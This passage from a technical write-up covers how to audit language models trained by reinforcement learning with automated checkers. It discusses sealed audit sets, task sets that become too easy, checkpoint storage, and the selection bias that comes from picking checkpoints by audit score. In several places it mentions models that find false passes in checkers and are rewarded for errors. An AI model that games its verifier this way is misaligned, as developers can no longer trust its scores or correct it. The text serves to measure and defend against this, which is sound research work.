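One safeguard is to divide the audit tasks at random into an open set for regular checks and a sealed set that nobody inspects. If accuracy starts at 80% on both sets and rises to 90% on the open set but only 83% on the sealed set, most of the improvement may be specific to the open tasks. The split leaves fewer tasks for regular checks unless more are collected.

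A set can also become too easy. Once every checkpoint scores close to 100%, the set can't show further improvement or the loss of skills that only harder tasks would test. Adding harder tasks solves this problem, but the new scores are no longer comparable with earlier ones. Suppose a checkpoint averages 90% on 300 tasks, and the developer replaces 100 tasks on which it scores 100% with new ones on which it scores 70%. Its average falls to 80% even though the model has not changed.

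If the tasks change during training, the developer can run saved checkpoints on the new tasks so that all checkpoints are compared on the same set. The main extra requirement is storage. A 14B model takes about 28 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so saving a checkpoint every ten steps of a 350-step run takes almost a terabyte.

A fixed pool of wrong programs can also miss errors that appear only during training. Gupta and Joshi point out that most published error rates for checkers come from fixed outputs and may underestimate how often a model finds false passes to exploit. Nobody seems to have measured this directly during reinforcement learning. Adding recent wrong programs to the old ones covers both kinds of error but requires sorting new programs for each audit.

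### When developers choose checkpoints by audit score

Choosing the checkpoint with the best audit score inflates that score, just as choosing by validation reward inflates the validation reward. Stopping runs with low audit scores, or keeping only the best of several runs, has a similar effect.

Choosing the checkpoint on one set of tasks and evaluating it on another keeps the selection from biasing the evaluation. UTRL uses separate validation and evaluation tasks for this reason. This requires a second set of tasks, which stays independent only as long as nobody uses its results to make further choices.

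Developers can use less compute by choosing a checkpoint by its validation reward and using the audit only to reject it if it scores below a fixed threshold. This selects less strongly on the audit score than picking the checkpoint with the highest one, but it may miss the best checkpoint.

Developers can have good reasons to use audit results in training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* reports experiments in which the model ended with fewer accepted errors when the audit covered a larger share of them. Errors outside the audited set can remain, so a developer who trains on one audit set needs a different one to measure how many are left.
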